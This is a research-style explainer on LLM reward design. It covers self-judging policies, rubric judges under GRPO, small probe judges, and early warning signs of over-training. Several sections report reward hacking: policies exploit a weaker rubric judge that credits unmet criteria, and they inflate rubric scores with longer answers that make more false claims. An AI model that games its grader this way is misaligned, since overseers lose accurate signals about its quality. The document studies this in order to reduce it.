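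Self-judgement is appealing because the judge grows with the policy. Moonshot's largest model grew from 1.04 trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion with *Kimi K3* (2026). A developer with a separate judge would have to find or train a better one at each such step. Sharing a network also saves memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, a separate frozen judge as large as DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter policy would take 3.2 TB, although DeepSeek stores much of its model at lower precision.

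### Shared errors and self-preference

A policy that judges its own answers can give a wrong date and then mark it correct. Suppose 70% of its answers contain the wrong date, and as a judge it prefers whichever date it assigns higher probability. Training will push that 70% towards 100%. If the right date had been more common, the same process would have removed the errors. Self-judgement can make a policy more consistent, but it can't correct a mistake that the policy makes confidently both when answering and when judging.

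Moonshot's training on checkable problems gives the judge some information from outside itself, but it is uncertain how much this helps it judge writing or advice. In Shi and colleagues' trial, the updated reward model improved at reasoning but hardly at chat or safety. Their training data differed from Moonshot's, but the result is a reason not to assume that a judge that gets better at assessing mathematics will also get better at assessing writing or advice.

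A judge's preference for its own answers has less effect in GRPO training because all the answers to a prompt come from the same policy. If a bonus for that policy's style raises every score by the same amount, it disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. If the bonus is larger for the policy's most typical answers, training will make its writing more uniform. The preference also makes the judge unsuitable for comparing the policy with other models.

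The evidence on self-grading in training is mostly indirect. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that gains on self-graded rubrics might not transfer to stronger evaluators. *Reward Engine* (2026) notes that language-model judges are sensitive to the order and presentation of answers. DeepSeek randomized the order for R1's labels, which addresses the sensitivity to order but not to presentation.

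### Adding a judge's score to a check

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot combined programmatic rewards with generative reward models for coding agents, search agents and other tasks. The reward models score qualities such as relevance, level of detail and the look of a finished product. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to make it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them.

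A check can limit the damage from a manipulated judge. If passing the tests earns 1 point and the judge adds at most 0.2, code that fails the tests can't outscore code that passes. This protection weakens under GRPO as the policy improves, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of scores within each group. In a group with rewards of 0, 0.2, 1 and 1.2, the judge's 0.2-point bonus for one passing answer over the other becomes 0.39 after division. If all four answers pass and score 1, 1, 1.2 and 1.2, the same bonus becomes 2.0, about five times as much. Once a policy passes nearly every test, the judge's scores determine most of what it learns. The algorithm for Kimi K2.5 avoids this amplification because it subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

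### A weaker and a stronger rubric judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tested how much the quality of a rubric judge matters. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, and all other settings were the same. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training.

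Every 25 steps, the team identified the criteria that the judge now credited but had not credited at the previous test, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
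| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

One judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, but by the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credit it gave was for things that, according to the whole panel, the policy had not done. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising when training ended at 0.316.

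Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer never stated. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but lacked the specific point. Splitting compound criteria into single points might prevent some of these mistakes, even with the same judge.

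The team also trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The share of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Larger policies did not exploit this judge more. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' experiment but not with NVIDIA's experience at much larger sizes. Each result comes from a single training run.

### High rubric scores for worse answers

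Correct marking did not guarantee better answers. When the panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the starting policy on 85.8% of prompts, but when it judged without them, it preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

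A stronger judge reduced this damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the remaining decline to what the rubrics leave out. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% goes to avoiding errors or unwanted content. It's much harder to list every way an answer could mislead than to list what it should contain. During training, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the team did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

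These findings also cast doubt on the HealthBench gains. About three-quarters of that test's weight also rewards including content, so a rising score may partly reflect longer answers. The panel's verdicts without rubrics aren't conclusive either, because they too come from language models. Some readers might prefer the more complete answers, but they would be unlikely to want the false claims.

### Can a small judge do the job?

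The stronger judge in that study costs much more to run. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters as cheaper judges. Some judges wrote a yes-or-no verdict. For others, called probes, the team froze the language model and trained a small classifier to predict the verdict from the model's internal state at the last token. GPT-4o supplied the labels.

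The table shows judges' accuracy on fixed science answers and the results of training a 4B policy with GRPO. The accuracy measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and weights met and unmet criteria equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. GPT-4o scored the policies, giving the starting policy 0.232.

| Judge | Accuracy on fixed answers | Trained policy's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
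| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with the 1.7B probe produced the best policy and took 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 hours for the 8B model that wrote its verdicts. The whole run was only about a fifth shorter, because judging happened in parallel and the policy's own work took most of the time.

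The two larger probes were more accurate on fixed answers, but policies trained with them were worse. Xie and colleagues found that these probes scored many of the policy's answers near the limit, so GRPO had little difference between scores to learn from. This may explain the worse policies, and it fits Razin and colleagues' theory of reward variance.

The comparison favors the probes in one respect, because they learned from GPT-4o's labels and GPT-4o also scored the finished policies. The 8B judge that wrote its verdicts was not trained on GPT-4o's labels. Judges fine-tuned on GPT-4o's verdicts still scored below the probes on fixed answers, with the best reaching 0.708. The team did not test these fine-tuned judges in reinforcement learning.

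The two studies measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether a small judge is good enough. Xie and colleagues used a rubric score, which can rise while answers get worse. They also had people compare the probe-trained policy with the starting policy, and people preferred the trained one on 72 of 100 prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel had the opposite preference when it ignored the rubrics. Their policy started from a model that could already follow instructions, whereas Xie and colleagues' 4B policy started from a base model, which had much more to gain from any sensible training. Xie and colleagues' human comparison was also small, and members of the research team judged it.

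A probe is similar to a scalar reward model, differing mainly in that the rest of the network stays frozen and the labels concern single criteria instead of overall preference. Like a reward model, it can lose accuracy when the answers come from different models. The 1.7B probe's accuracy dropped from 0.835 to 0.741 on a test with answers from two other language models.

### What remains of the original problem

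For the tasks they cover, programmatic checks remove most of the problem of keeping the reward accurate as the policy improves. For other tasks, rubrics and self-judgement change who has to keep up with the policy. Whoever writes a rubric must anticipate how an answer could go wrong, and a stronger policy may go wrong in ways that nobody listed. Rubrics can become outdated just as training comparisons do, which is why Li and colleagues had a stronger model revise theirs during training. *Reward Engine* instead tests a reward against counterexamples and repairs it before use, then keeps it fixed.

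A policy that judges itself needs no second network, but it still has to use compute to generate a verdict for every answer or pair. A good separate judge is expensive, so developers are tempted to use a weaker one. In the medical runs, using a weaker judge led to much more exploitation.

Knowing when to stop training also remains difficult. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge's own reward kept rising until the end or close to it, even when the panel's reward had peaked long before. They propose a warning sign that needs no stronger model. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the probabilities, the more the policy has absorbed the rubric. This measure had correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's rubric scores and peaked within 100 steps of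 them.

However, it can't reveal what the rubric omits. The team noticed that the answers were getting worse by having three models more capable than the policy compare them without the rubric. The developer of the strongest model has no more capable models to use this way. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge only as accurate as the policy can at best halve the number of human labels needed to evaluate the policy, so people still have to read many of the answers.
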